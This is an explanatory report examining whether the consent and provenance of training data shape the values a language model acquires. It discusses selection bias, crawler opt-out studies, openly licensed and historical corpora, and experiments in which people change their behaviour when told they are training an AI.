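# Whether consent in how training data was obtained affects the values a model acquires

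## What consent, provenance and learned values mean, and how they could be linked

Large AI models learn from records of what people have written, said and done. Some people provide these records for training, some put them online for other reasons, and some never find out that anyone made a record. Lawyers and ethicists treat the difference mostly as a matter of privacy and ownership. A separate question is whether the way a developer obtains the data affects what the model comes to favour, refuse and recommend.

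Suppose a developer builds two models of the same design, keeping the code, the amount of text and every later step the same. The first learns from a million conversations donated by speakers who knew the recordings would be used to train an AI. The second learns from a million conversations that phones and wearable cameras recorded without the speakers' knowledge. Would the two models end up with different values, and if so, how would the way the conversations were obtained have caused the difference?

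### Where human data enter a model

A language model is a large network of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts to make the model better at predicting text. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes this as learning how likely each token (a word or a fragment of one) is, given the tokens around it.

The first and largest stage, pretraining, repeats this exercise over an enormous body of text. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, learned from 570 gigabytes, and developers have since used far more. The text reflects people's attitudes, so a model that predicts well how a quarrel between neighbours continues has picked up regularities in how neighbours treat each other.

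Fine-tuning comes later and shapes how the model behaves, using a much smaller, chosen dataset, such as example answers written by contractors. Developers also ask labellers to compare two answers and mark the better one. They use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which learns to score answers roughly as the labellers would, and then use its scores to train the main model. This makes the labellers' judgements part of the training data. One careless mark has little effect, but if many labellers err in the same direction, the reward model applies their error to every answer it scores.

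Few dispute that data shape behaviour at these stages. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) write in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* that model behaviour "tends to emulate the structure and composition" of both pretraining and fine-tuning data. They are summarising earlier training studies, and "structure and composition" includes format and subject matter as well as attitude, so the remark does not establish how much the data affect values in particular.

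### What counts as a model's values

This report defines a model's values by its behaviour, as the stable tendencies in what it favours, refuses and recommends across situations. This definition leaves open whether the model has feelings or convictions.

Researchers can measure such tendencies by giving a model many situations and counting how often it responds in each way. They might ask for advice where two goods conflict (a friend wants an honest opinion of a bad novel), use survey questions written for people, make requests that a careful person would turn down, or set a long task in which cheating looks easy to hide. A single answer is weak evidence because a change of wording can flip it. A model's questionnaire answers may also differ from its behavior during a task. Two models trained on the same data from different random starting points already differ somewhat, so a careful comparison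 of datasets needs several training runs on each and a gap between the groups larger than the spread within them.

Much of the worry about data taken without agreement concerns what a model memorizes rather than the values it acquires. Brown and colleagues describe an attack on GPT-2, an early language model, that recovered a person's full name, address and phone number. This was a privacy breach, but the model might give the same advice and refuse the same requests if it had never seen those details.

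### The parts of consent

Consent here means that a person knows about a particular use of their data, could refuse it without penalty, and agrees to it. Agreeing to some other use is not enough.

*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) traces the idea of consent to medicine, from the Nuremberg Code, written in response to wartime medical atrocities, to the bioethics of the 1970s, under which a patient had to be able to decide, have adequate information and choose voluntarily. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, consent must be a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of agreement, and the person may withdraw it at any time.

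Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that anyone can meet this standard for generative AI. A voice actor who agrees to audiobook narration cannot foresee the same model imitating their voice in a political endorsement or hate speech. Withdrawing consent hardly works either, since the data's influence stays in the parameters unless the developer retrains the model. Brown and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about private information that other people repeat. If Alice tells Bob something private and Bob repeats it to Charlie, the information stays in the dataset through Bob's messages even after all of Alice's are removed.

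Applied strictly, these arguments leave almost no training data that anyone has consented to, and the first of the two models could not exist. But they mostly concern what a model later produces and the people whom the data mention. What a model learns depends more on what the contributors knew and could do when the data were created and when a developer collected them. A donor and a person recorded by a hidden microphone clearly differ in what they knew and could do.

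Lack of consent is also different from lack of awareness. An employee may know that software logs every keystroke but have no way to turn it off. A customer may agree to a use they know almost nothing about by ticking a box without reading the terms, as most people seem to do. Awareness can also be partial. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a California lawsuit involving a woman who called a Chipotle restaurant and heard that the call would be recorded. She alleges that she had no notice that SoundHound, the AI company whose voice agent answered, would keep the conversation to improve its models.

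### Kinds of data, from donated to coerced

The entries show whether each of the main kinds of training data typically meets the three conditions, but individual datasets will differ.

| Kind of data | Does the person know of the training? | Could the person refuse? | Has the person agreed to this use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paid | Yes | Usually, though less so for someone who depends on the income | Yes |
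| Licensed | The rights holder does; the writer may not | The rights holder could | The rights holder has |
| Public, but not meant for training | Often not when posting | Only through an opt-out, if the developer honours it | No |
| Covertly recorded | No | No | No |
| Taken from private spaces (homes, messages, closed groups) | Sometimes | Seldom | No |
| Labelled under coercion | Often | No | In form only |

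The rows can't be ranked on a single scale, because a coerced labeller may know far more about the training than the author of an old forum post but is less free. Payment also doesn't guarantee consent from everyone whose work is used. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, mentions reports that OpenAI asked contractors, through a data firm called Handshake AI, to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs, with instructions to remove confidential material. The contractors presumably agreed, but their former colleagues and employers, whose work may be in those files, may not have.

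Public text is the largest and most awkward category. Brown and colleagues warn against confusing text that anyone can find with text meant for everyone, because the writer of a public post may have had only acquaintances in mind, and some people post private facts about others to hurt them. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition tool from billions of photographs on social media and other sites without telling the people in them. A website can ask companies not to collect its pages through a machine-readable file called robots.txt, but Pistilli and Trevelin note that this request, known as a crawler opt-out, is not legally binding.

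Lawful use does not imply consent either. The GDPR recognises grounds other than consent, including a company's "legitimate interest". According to PPC Land (2026), a Cologne court accepted that ground in May 2025 for Meta's training on public posts by adult users. PPC Land also cites a survey in which only seven percent of German Meta users wanted their data to train AI. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that EU member states now back amendments that would explicitly name legitimate interest as a basis for AI training. Their text also drops an unconditional right to object that the European Commission had proposed.

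Placing a document in the table requires knowing its provenance, the record of where data came from, who made them, and under what conditions someone obtained them. Often no such record exists. Longpre and colleagues found that developers commonly bundle data without tracking the original sources or the creators' intentions, and that the problem is worst in collections assembled from hundreds of other datasets. LAION-5B, a widely used set of captioned images, was taken down from a major hosting platform only after reports that it contained thousands of child sexual abuse images. Because provenance records are often missing, researchers cannot simply sort an existing training corpus into consented and unconsented halves and train a model on each.

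### Three recent cases

Meta's smart glasses carry a camera and microphones in an ordinary-looking frame. The Hamburg data protection authority took a pair apart and reported in September 2026 that the recording light is essentially invisible outdoors. On the newer version, the light stays off while the wearer asks the AI about the surroundings. According to PPC Land, the regulator concluded that bystanders generally cannot consent to AI training because they rarely know that any AI is involved. Soares cites a study by the German organisation HateAid in which 61% of adults did not recognise the light as a recording signal. Hong (2026), in *'Feeding the beast'*, describes an American lawsuit whose plaintiffs argue that even a bystander who agrees to be filmed has not agreed to the AI use. Meta disputes the claims, and no court has found them proven.

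Meta's own employees did know they were being observed. In April 2026 the company announced software that would capture US employees' mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots, so that its models could learn how people use computers. Staff at first could not opt out, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta suspended the programme after an engineer found that the collected data, including private conversations, were accessible across the company. Meta has not said whether it trained a model on the data. The stated aim was also to teach a skill, handling dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, so any effect on a model's values would have been a side effect.

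Meeting-transcription tools let one participant choose for everyone in the meeting. Plaintiffs accuse Otter.ai of recording conversations without everyone's consent and using them to train its models. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that a federal court let the core claims proceed in August 2026 without deciding whether they are true. A complaint against Granola, a rival that captures sound directly from the user's computer, alleges that the company uses anonymised meeting data for training by default on some plans. The account holder can opt out, but Bleicher and Landis point out that participants without an account cannot.

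These cases document how companies gathered data, or allegedly did. In none of them has anyone measured what a model learned as a result.

### Why consent can act only through the data

Consider what a training step does. It takes a stretch of text, checks how probable the model found each actual next token, and shifts the parameters to make those tokens more probable. In symbols, pretraining lowers the quantity

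loss = − Σ log p(token *t* | tokens before *t*)

summed over the whole text. The sum contains the tokens and the probabilities that the parameters assign to them. It has no term for how anybody came by the text. The same is true when a developer fine-tunes on written answers, and a reward model gets only the question, the two answers and a mark for the better one.

Now write *D* for the data, in the order in which training goes through them, and *R* for the recipe: the design of the network, the settings and the random starting point. The finished parameters *θ* are then a function of those two things,

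*θ* = *T*(*D*, *R*)

and the model's behaviour in any given situation depends on *θ*. Suppose the donated conversations and the covert ones happened to match character for character. With the same recipe they would give the same parameters and therefore the same values, whatever their history. A couple's argument over a credit-card bill pushes the parameters the same way whether the couple sent it in or a television picked it up. Statisticians would say that the data and the recipe screen off consent: for someone who already knows both, learning whether the speakers agreed adds nothing to a prediction of how the model will behave.

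Although the training process has no access to the data's history, the developer may know it and act on it. Meta told Fortune that it filters the data it reviews to help remove identifying information. Such filtering changes *D*, while giving less weight to a doubtful source changes *R*. A later training corpus may also include news stories about how the developer got its earlier data, and these would affect the model in the same way as any other text.

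It would be a mistake to read the argument as showing that consent makes no difference to a model. Real datasets gathered under such different conditions would never match. The argument locates the effect: consent matters to a model's values if it changes the data, or what the developer does with them, or leaves some trace in them. (Moral reasons to respect consent do not depend on any of this.) As a causal chain:

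conditions of collection → what the data contain → parameters → behaviour

There are at least five ways in which the first link could hold.

- Some data drop out. Where people can refuse, some will, and those who do may differ from those who agree. Donors may also keep back the conversation about the affair or the debt. The gap between what enters a dataset and the whole it is taken to represent is selection bias.
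- People behave differently when they know that someone is watching or recording them, or that their words will train an AI. This is the observer effect, and it alters the conversation before any dataset exists.
- Labels made under pressure may record something other than judgement. A worker who cannot refuse, or who has a quota to meet, has reason to mark whichever answer will get past the supervisor.
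- Contributors respond. People who discover that a company has taken their work may block its crawlers, delete what they posted, or write differently from then on, which changes the next dataset.
- Permission sometimes appears in the text. A transcript may open with a consent statement, and a leaked email may contain the words "please keep this between us". Here a model could learn from the permission, or the lack of it, directly.

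The routes from consent to a model's values depend on different parts of consent. Selection depends on whether people are free to refuse, while the observer effect depends on what they believe about being recorded, whether or not they have a choice. Meta's employees could not at first opt out, so no one could be missing from the data through refusal, but they had good reason to type as people do when they are watched. When someone is recorded without knowing it and gives permission afterwards, the recording captures unguarded behaviour, and selection happens only when the person decides whether to release it. A result about covert recordings therefore may not apply to coerced labels, although both count as data obtained without consent.

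The training data for the two models in the opening example would also differ in ways other than consent. Donated conversations would probably come from people with some spare time and an interest in technology, and many would be typed. The covertly recorded ones would be speech, full of interruptions and transcription errors, from whoever happened to be near a device. If the second model turned out blunter than the first, the cause might be its training on recorded speech rather than the lack of consent.

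## Which data remain when permission is required

Selection bias could change a model's values if people who agree to share their data differ from those who refuse in ways that show in their words, such as how they argue or whom they distrust. Survey statisticians worked out how to calculate this kind of bias long ago, and websites publish their refusals, so researchers can measure part of the effect directly.

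### How large the bias can be

Take some trait *Y* of a piece of data. It might be 1 if a conversation contains a quarrel about money and 0 if it does not. Let *R* be 1 if the people involved agree to its use and 0 if they refuse. Then the selection bias is

mean of *Y* among consenters − mean of *Y* among all = Cov(*Y*, *R*) / P(*R* = 1)

Here P(*R* = 1) is the share of the data that people agree to release. The covariance, Cov(*Y*, *R*), measures how the trait and agreement to release vary together. It is positive if people are more willing to release data with the trait than other data, and negative if they are less willing.

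The formula follows from the definition of covariance, which is the mean of the product *YR* minus the product of the means of *Y* and *R*. Because *R* is 0 for refused data, the mean of *YR* equals P(*R* = 1) times the mean of *Y* among consenters. Subtracting P(*R* = 1) times the overall mean of *Y*, then dividing by P(*R* = 1), gives the left side of the formula.

Suppose 30% of household conversations contain a quarrel about money, and people release 20% of these but 40% of the others. They then release 34% of all conversations (6% with a quarrel and 28% without), so 6/34, or 17.6%, of the released conversations contain a quarrel. A model trained on them would learn from data that make home life look much more peaceful than it is.

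The bias is zero whenever the covariance is zero. This happens if everyone agrees, if all the data have the trait to the same degree, or if people's reasons for refusing are unrelated to the trait. A low consent rate therefore does not distort a dataset by itself. For example, a random sample of one conversation in twenty would contain roughly the same share of quarrels as the full set.

The bias also equals the share of data that people refuse to provide, multiplied by the gap between consenters and refusers. Neither formula includes the total amount of data, so a developer who collected ten times as many conversations in the same way would get a more precise estimate with the same bias.

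Developers can sometimes correct for differences in refusal rates by weighting. If young people refuse more often than old people, each conversation from a young donor can count for more in training. But this works only if the young people who agree resemble those who refuse. Weighting by age can't replace conversations that couples withhold because they quarrelled in them.

### What health researchers have measured

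Health researchers have studied this bias for decades. A hospital holds records on all its patients, including those who decline to join a study, and an ethics committee will sometimes let researchers compare the two groups. *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* (Kho, Duffett and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 17 such comparisons covering 161,604 eligible patients, of whom 66.9% agreed to the use of their records. Participants and non-participants differed in characteristics such as age, sex, education, income and health. But the direction and size of the differences varied from study to study, so there is no standard correction for AI developers to use.

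At that rate of consent, the bias is about a third of the gap between people who consent and people who refuse. It could be much larger for AI training. If the only donors were the 7% of German Meta users who said in a survey that they wanted their data used to train AI, the bias would be 93% of the gap.

Consent also varies from one item to the next. In *Automating dynamic consent decisions for the processing of social media data*, Norval and Henderson (2019) showed 67 British adults items from their own Facebook profiles, such as photographs, check-ins and liked pages. The participants decided whether it would be appropriate to share each item with a particular audience, such as researchers, clinicians or the general public. Algorithms trained on these decisions could predict new ones with reasonable accuracy. The study did not look for bias in the resulting data, but if an algorithm can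 predict refusal from the features of an item and its owner, then refusal is related to those features, and the covariance for at least some traits is not zero.

Recruitment for the study was itself selective. Norval and Henderson asked the administrators of 50 Facebook support groups to pass on an invitation, but this had little success and drew a few negative replies. Of the 100 people they did recruit, a third did not finish. Those who finished had been willing to connect their Facebook accounts to an experiment, so a system trained on their answers to consent for everyone else would probably consent too readily. They may also have answered differently because they knew about the study, and only an experiment that varies awareness separately from participation can separate that effect from selection.

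### Which websites refuse AI crawlers

Someone who collects private conversations never sees the ones that people withhold. Websites are easier to study, because a site that refuses AI crawlers is usually still open to ordinary readers.

In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) compared reputable news sites with misinformation sites, using labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news sources. They downloaded each site's robots.txt file from servers in seven places around the world and looked for rules against 63 AI crawlers. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones had rules barring at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites.

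The difference is recent. In archived copies, the share of reputable sites that restrict AI crawlers was 23% in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its crawler GPTBot. It rose to 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025, while the share among misinformation sites rose only from 4.6% to 9.2%.

Suppose a developer responded by dropping every site that blocks any AI crawler. Their counts show what would remain.

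| | Reputable sites | Misinformation sites | Misinformation as a share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a robots.txt file | 3,179 | 493 | 13.4% |
| Block at least one AI crawler | 1,908 | 45 | 2.3% |
| Remain after exclusion | 1,271 | 448 | 26.1% |

The formula gives the same rise as the table, apart from rounding. Let *Y* be 1 for a misinformation site and *R* be 1 for a site that blocks no AI crawler. Then P(*R* = 1) is 1,719/3,672, or 0.468, and the covariance of *Y* and *R* is 0.0592. Dividing the covariance by P(*R* = 1) gives 0.126.

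The 13.4% and 26.1% figures depend on how many sites of each kind Media Bias/Fact Check had rated, so they don't describe the web as a whole. The relative change is more general. The exclusion leaves 91% of the misinformation sites and 40% of the reputable ones, which multiplies the number of misinformation sites per reputable site by about 2.3, whatever the starting ratio.

The calculation counts sites rather than text, although a national newspaper may publish far more text than a conspiracy blog. It also treats any block as full exclusion, when most blocks name particular crawlers. In the archived files from May 2025, 52.5% of reputable sites and 4.8% of misinformation sites blocked GPTBot. Applying only those rates would raise the misinformation share to about 24%. However, the table leaves out sites with no robots.txt file, which makes the rise look smaller. These sites, which crawlers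 may treat as open, are more common in the misinformation group. With them included, the share would rise from 16.9% to 31.1%.

Some sites also set their servers to block visitors that identify themselves as AI crawlers. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested pages under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites appeared to refuse. Reputable sites were more likely to block both ClaudeBot and a second Anthropic crawler (16.9% against 9.8%). The two kinds of site therefore differ much more in what their robots.txt files disallow than in what their servers block. A developer who honours robots.txt would lose far more of the reputable sites than one who ignores it and collects every page the servers return.

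Popularity explains only part of the gap. Among sites that block AI crawlers, the reputable and misinformation groups are similar within roughly the 10,000 most visited sites but differ below that rank. Reputable publishers may also have more staff, or articles they hope to sell. These commercial reasons have little to do with attitudes, but they would still bias the data because the bias depends only on which sites refuse.

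The refusal usually comes from the publisher, not the people who wrote the articles. Silence is also weak evidence of consent, since the owner of an old site may never have heard of GPTBot. And many owners refuse in other ways. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) examined DataComp, a dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web. They estimated that at least 122 million samples carry a copyright notice and between 9% and 13% contain watermarks. Among samples from the 50 largest sources, 60% came from websites whose terms of service prohibit scraping. Photographers have also refused by leaving a platform. A study of robots.txt files therefore undercounts refusals, and nobody knows whether the refusals it misses come from the same kinds of site as the ones it counts.

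### What changed in models trained without the refused pages

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues counted websites but did not train any models. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) measures how opt-outs affect a model. Its "data compliance gap" is the difference in performance between a model trained on a full web corpus and an otherwise identical model trained without pages from sites that have opted out.

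The researchers started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages that a classifier had selected for educational value. They removed all pages from sites that, in January 2025, blocked at least one of a list of AI crawlers, including pages collected before the site objected. The remaining corpus was 8% smaller. Its mix of subjects and formats changed little overall, but it had less news, less science and technology writing, and a larger share of personal blogs.

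They then trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on each corpus, using 100 billion tokens each time. Across ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the compliant model averaged 42.8 and the other 42.5. The compliant model's lead comes from a single test, Winogrande, on which it scored 5.3 points higher. Without that test, the other model leads by 0.3 points. With only one model per corpus, both differences are too small to mean much.

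The compliant model did perform noticeably worse on questions in which someone had altered facts to mislead a language model, and on questions about facts from tables and lists. Fan and colleagues suggest that newspaper articles help a model to recognise falsehoods and that many newspapers have opted out. Another of their experiments gives some reason to doubt this conjecture. They removed 1,158 news publishers from the compliant corpus and trained a third model. Its general average was 42.6, and it did no worse on questions about political claims or about facts that change over time.

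They think republishing is part of the reason, since an article that its publisher has withdrawn may still be on somebody's blog. The share of documents with a passage of 50 tokens matching a *New York Times* article fell only from 0.354% to 0.267% after the opt-outs. The example of Alice, Bob and Charlie showed the same problem with private messages. Because some copies survive, the experiment understates the effect of removing every copy.

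Fan and colleagues also tried adding refused pages back, one subject at a time, at the end of a compliant model's training. Only medical pages made a consistent difference. In a model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, they raised the score on a set of health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9. In other subjects, the gap was smaller after this longer training than after 100 billion tokens.

These tests measure knowledge rather than values. Among the general tests, Social IQA comes closest to an exception. It asks about everyday social situations, and the compliant model scored 41.5 against the other model's 40.4. But a model can know how an insulted guest is likely to react without tending to be polite. Resistance to falsified claims is closer to a disposition, since a model might fail by going along with whatever it reads, but it might equally fail because it never learned the fact. No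 one tested how either model gives advice or responds to requests that a careful person would refuse.

The results also do not show the effect of the shift from 13.4% to 26.1%. The educational filter had probably removed many misinformation sites before the opt-outs could make them more prominent. If so, a developer's ordinary quality filters may undo some of the bias that refusal creates, though only for traits that the filters detect.

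### Corpora of free-to-use text

Removing the sites that object is the weaker way to require permission, because it treats silence as agreement. A stricter developer could use only text that the owner has licensed for anyone to use or whose copyright has expired.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues built such a corpus and described it in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025). It contains eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, court decisions, British parliamentary debates, wikis, patents, textbooks and old books. The two 7-billion-parameter models they trained on it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size and training compute.

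The corpus comes closer to consent than a web crawl, but it still falls short of the definition used here. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that an open licence does not necessarily mean the owner considered AI training. A programmer who released code in 2009 agreed in general terms to any future use, without knowing what the uses would be. For works whose copyright has expired, nobody agreed, because the law stopped requiring permission, and most of the authors had died before anyone could have asked them.

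Requiring text to be openly licensed or in the public domain leaves an unusual sample of human writing. Scientists, civil servants, judges, programmers and encyclopaedia editors release a great deal of text under open terms, or work under rules that place it in the public domain, while people writing about their hobbies or families rarely think about licences. Kandpal and colleagues note that their corpus contains few personal blogs or tutorials and little about hobbies or sports. In the corpus of Fan and colleagues, which excludes text whose owners objected, the share of personal blogs rose. Since one rule can reduce the share of a kind of writing that the other increases, it makes little sense to ask what "consented data" do to a model without saying which rule produced them.

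This selection affects the models' abilities. In a controlled comparison of models with 1.7 billion parameters, the one trained on the Common Pile did best on tests of scientific and scholarly knowledge. It did significantly worse than models trained on ordinary web text on three tests of common sense, which include questions about how an everyday scene continues or how to do a household task. A model trained on little text about ordinary life might also give different advice about it. That would be a difference in values, but Kandpal and colleagues tested only capabilities.

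Apertus, a pair of Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, follows the weaker rule on a much larger scale. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained the models on 15 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages in more than 1,800 languages. They checked the robots.txt files of the largest web domains in January 2025 and applied any refusal to pages collected since 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest. Where they could not find a file, they treated the site as available. Apertus therefore learned mainly from the contemporary web, like the compliant model of Fan and colleagues. They also ran safety tests, but one finished model's scores cannot show how much the opt-outs affected them.

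### Old texts and old attitudes

Copyright lasts for decades, so text that can be used without permission tends to be old. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) report in *Toxicity of the Commons* that most texts in Common Corpus, then the largest public-domain dataset for training language models, come from the 18th and 19th centuries. Many writers of that period took for granted ideas about race, women and empire that most readers now reject, and a model trained on their work learns to predict text that expresses those ideas.

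The usual toxicity filters are poorly suited to removing harmful passages from old documents because they learned from modern web text. Arnett and colleagues tried one on a sample of Common Corpus and found that it worked poorly. It gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and overreacted to words such as "fear" and "army". In one collection of historical newspapers, a word that often appears on lists of banned words always referred to a female animal. Scanning errors in old documents make filtering harder still. Such filters throw out harmless text and can miss harmful text, because a 19th-century columnist could argue that a whole people was unfit for public office in the language of a parliamentary report, without a single insult. Kandpal and colleagues relied on filters trained on online comments, although their corpus includes many books from before 1929.

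Arnett and colleagues built a classifier for old text instead, called Celadon. It scores each passage from 0 to 3 for bias about race or origin, gender, religion and disability, and for violence. Because old text is scarce, they prefer not to delete what it finds. They have a language model attach a content warning to mildly toxic passages and rewrite the worst ones, so the developer's reaction to old attitudes becomes part of the training data too. (Apertus has the reverse mismatch. Its developers trained most of their toxicity filters on these annotated old texts and then applied them to recent web pages.)

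How much prejudice is found in such a corpus depends on the threshold for counting text as prejudiced. In *The German Commons*, Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) assembled 154.56 billion tokens of openly licensed German, of which 82% are news and cultural texts, largely historical. They warn of a "nostalgia bias", but after running the toxicity classifier Celadon on about 385,000 paragraphs, they concluded that the corpus contains very little toxic content because no paragraph scored above 3 in any category.

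The absence of scores above 3 doesn't show that the texts are mild, because Celadon's scale for each category stops at 3. As Arnett and colleagues define the scale, a 2 means that a text clearly expresses biased beliefs, and a 3 can mean that it openly promotes hatred. About 5% of the sampled paragraphs scored 2 or 3 for race or origin. The true share could be higher or lower, because Celadon makes mistakes and the sample drew similar numbers of paragraphs from large and small sources. But if the share is near 5%, a model would have a lot of this material to learn from.

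### Models trained only on the past

Several groups have trained models entirely on historical text. If training on old writing gives a model old values, the effect should be easiest to see in these models.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Two of them, with 107 million and 349 million parameters, continued the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" as a newspaper column. The smaller model produced a hostile stereotype of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for communal office. The larger one wrote in the tone of a demographic study and invented the numbers, comparing 700,000 foreign Jews with 82,000 in the whole province. The larger model continued a neutral opening for a news report from Warsaw with a birth notice.

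This directly shows that the trained models had learned the hostile column as a genre, but it falls well short of showing a stable tendency. The prompt named the topic, and a model trained on the modern web might continue the same phrase similarly, since the web contains plenty of antisemitic text, old and new. A better test would give both kinds of model many ordinary situations in which a character's religion is incidental, and count how often the religion changes the outcome.

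Talkie, one of the largest historical models, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to interact with either Talkie or GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model. Participants predicted whether their model would call various morally contested situations good, bad or neither. Those who used Talkie became less inclined to believe that people in the past were more moral than people today.

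The experiment measured changes in people's beliefs, not the values of either model. Its result suggests that modern readers found something in Talkie's answers less admirable than they had expected. Even a full table of both models' verdicts would be hard to interpret, because GPT-5.5 differs from Talkie in size and training as well as in the age of its data. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff date.

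Fine-tuning can also introduce modern attitudes into a historical model, because developers often use examples or feedback from a modern model to teach it to answer questions. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to avoid this with TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. They took the answers in its fine-tuning data from documents of the period and allowed almost no words that were not in the source passage. A model built this way would suit a study of values better than one fine-tuned with a modern model's examples or feedback, but Luo and colleagues tested general ability and knowledge of events before and after the cutoff, not values.

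Even a careful test of this kind would compare periods more than conditions of consent. Old books differ from web pages in age, subject and formality, and hardly any of their authors had an opinion about machine learning. They also give a selective picture of their own time. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for how well language models represent the past, starts from the warning that the written record is "only a biased sample of past behavior". Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books digitised from Harvard's library collections. Such a corpus leaves out a farm labourer of 1880 whose views nobody printed, just as a corpus that requires permission leaves out someone who refused to take part.

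## How people behave when they know they are observed or training an AI

Even if nobody refused to take part, the observer effect could distort a dataset. A couple who let a company record their kitchen may put off an argument about the credit-card bill, so the recording shows a calmer household than the real one.

At least two motives could change how people behave. People who expect to be judged may try to look good, and people who know that a machine will learn from them may try to teach it something, whether or not anyone is watching. Researchers have measured both kinds of change, but nearly always in people and rarely in models trained on their behavior. Most of the direct evidence on how people act when training an AI comes from Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis, whose experiments all use the same bargaining game.

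### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) suggests how to split a sum of money with another (the responder), who can accept or reject the offer. If the responder accepts, the two split the money as proposed. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing.

Responders often reject offers below about 30% of the sum, even though someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. Proposers seem to expect this. They offer around 40% on average, and less in the dictator game, where the other player cannot reject the offer. One prominent explanation for the rejections is that a low offer makes people angry enough to give up money to punish the proposer.

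The ultimatum game suits the study of training data because a responder who rejects a $3 offer gives up that money, whereas anyone can say in a survey that AI should be fair without giving up anything.

### Teaching an AI to make fair offers

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people from the online research platform Prolific play 24 rounds as responders. The offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10, and the screen labeled half of them as coming from another person and half as coming from an AI. The researchers told 110 randomly selected participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training.

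The informed group rejected more of the offers that the researchers defined as unfair ($1 to $3) and accepted fair offers about as often as the control group did. They may have rejected unfair offers simply to earn more later. Participants received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 cost them 15 cents if the computer later chose that round and nothing otherwise. They would receive 15% in the follow-up session, so an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $3 could earn the person who trained it an extra 30 cents.

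To test this explanation, Treiman and colleagues ran a second experiment with about 335 people and added a group who learned that only other participants would face the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to face the AI themselves, and both groups rejected more than the control group. The table shows how far each informed group's acceptance fell below the control group's, in standard deviations (the typical spread between individuals). The figures are rough conversions from the published test statistics and group sizes. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

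| Who would face the AI | Drop in acceptance of unfair offers | Drop in acceptance of fair offers |
|---|---|---|
| The participant (first experiment) | 0.36 | None |
| The participant (second experiment) | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Only other people (second experiment) | 0.69 | 0.29 |

The lower acceptance of fair offers in the second experiment seems to come from the $4 offers. The groups did not differ at $5 and $6, so the informed participants appear to have applied a stricter standard of fairness rather than rejecting more offers of every size.

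Treiman and colleagues point out that even participants who trained an AI for strangers may have done so partly because they expected other people to return the favour, not purely from kindness. Participants were also not told how the AI would learn, so they had to guess what a rejection would teach it.

The researchers also acknowledge that 15 cents is little to give up, and that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher. But small stakes may be realistic for much AI training data. People usually give up nothing by rewording a message to a chatbot, so even a weak motive could be enough to make them do it. The finding is a poorer guide to how employees behave when their salary depends on what the software records.

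The two motives are also hard to separate. Participants in the training groups saw a picture of a webcam in every round, with a caption reminding them that the offer would train an AI. The picture may have caused some of the extra rejections by suggesting that someone was watching. Members of the control group had also consented to a study and presumably knew that researchers would look at their choices. So the experiments measure the effect of being told about AI training and seeing a picture of a webcam, on top of the ordinary awareness of being in a study. They can't show how differently either group would have behaved if nobody were recording.

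### Whether the change lasts and whether people intend it

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported the same shift across five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers told participants who returned to play again that their choices would not train an AI this time. Those who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers.

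Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit, but participants might also have wanted to be consistent, or some may not have believed that the training had stopped. Telling people that the training has ended does not restore their earlier behaviour, at least not at once. A developer who wanted a sample of unaffected behaviour could not get it just by removing the notice and continuing to record the same users.

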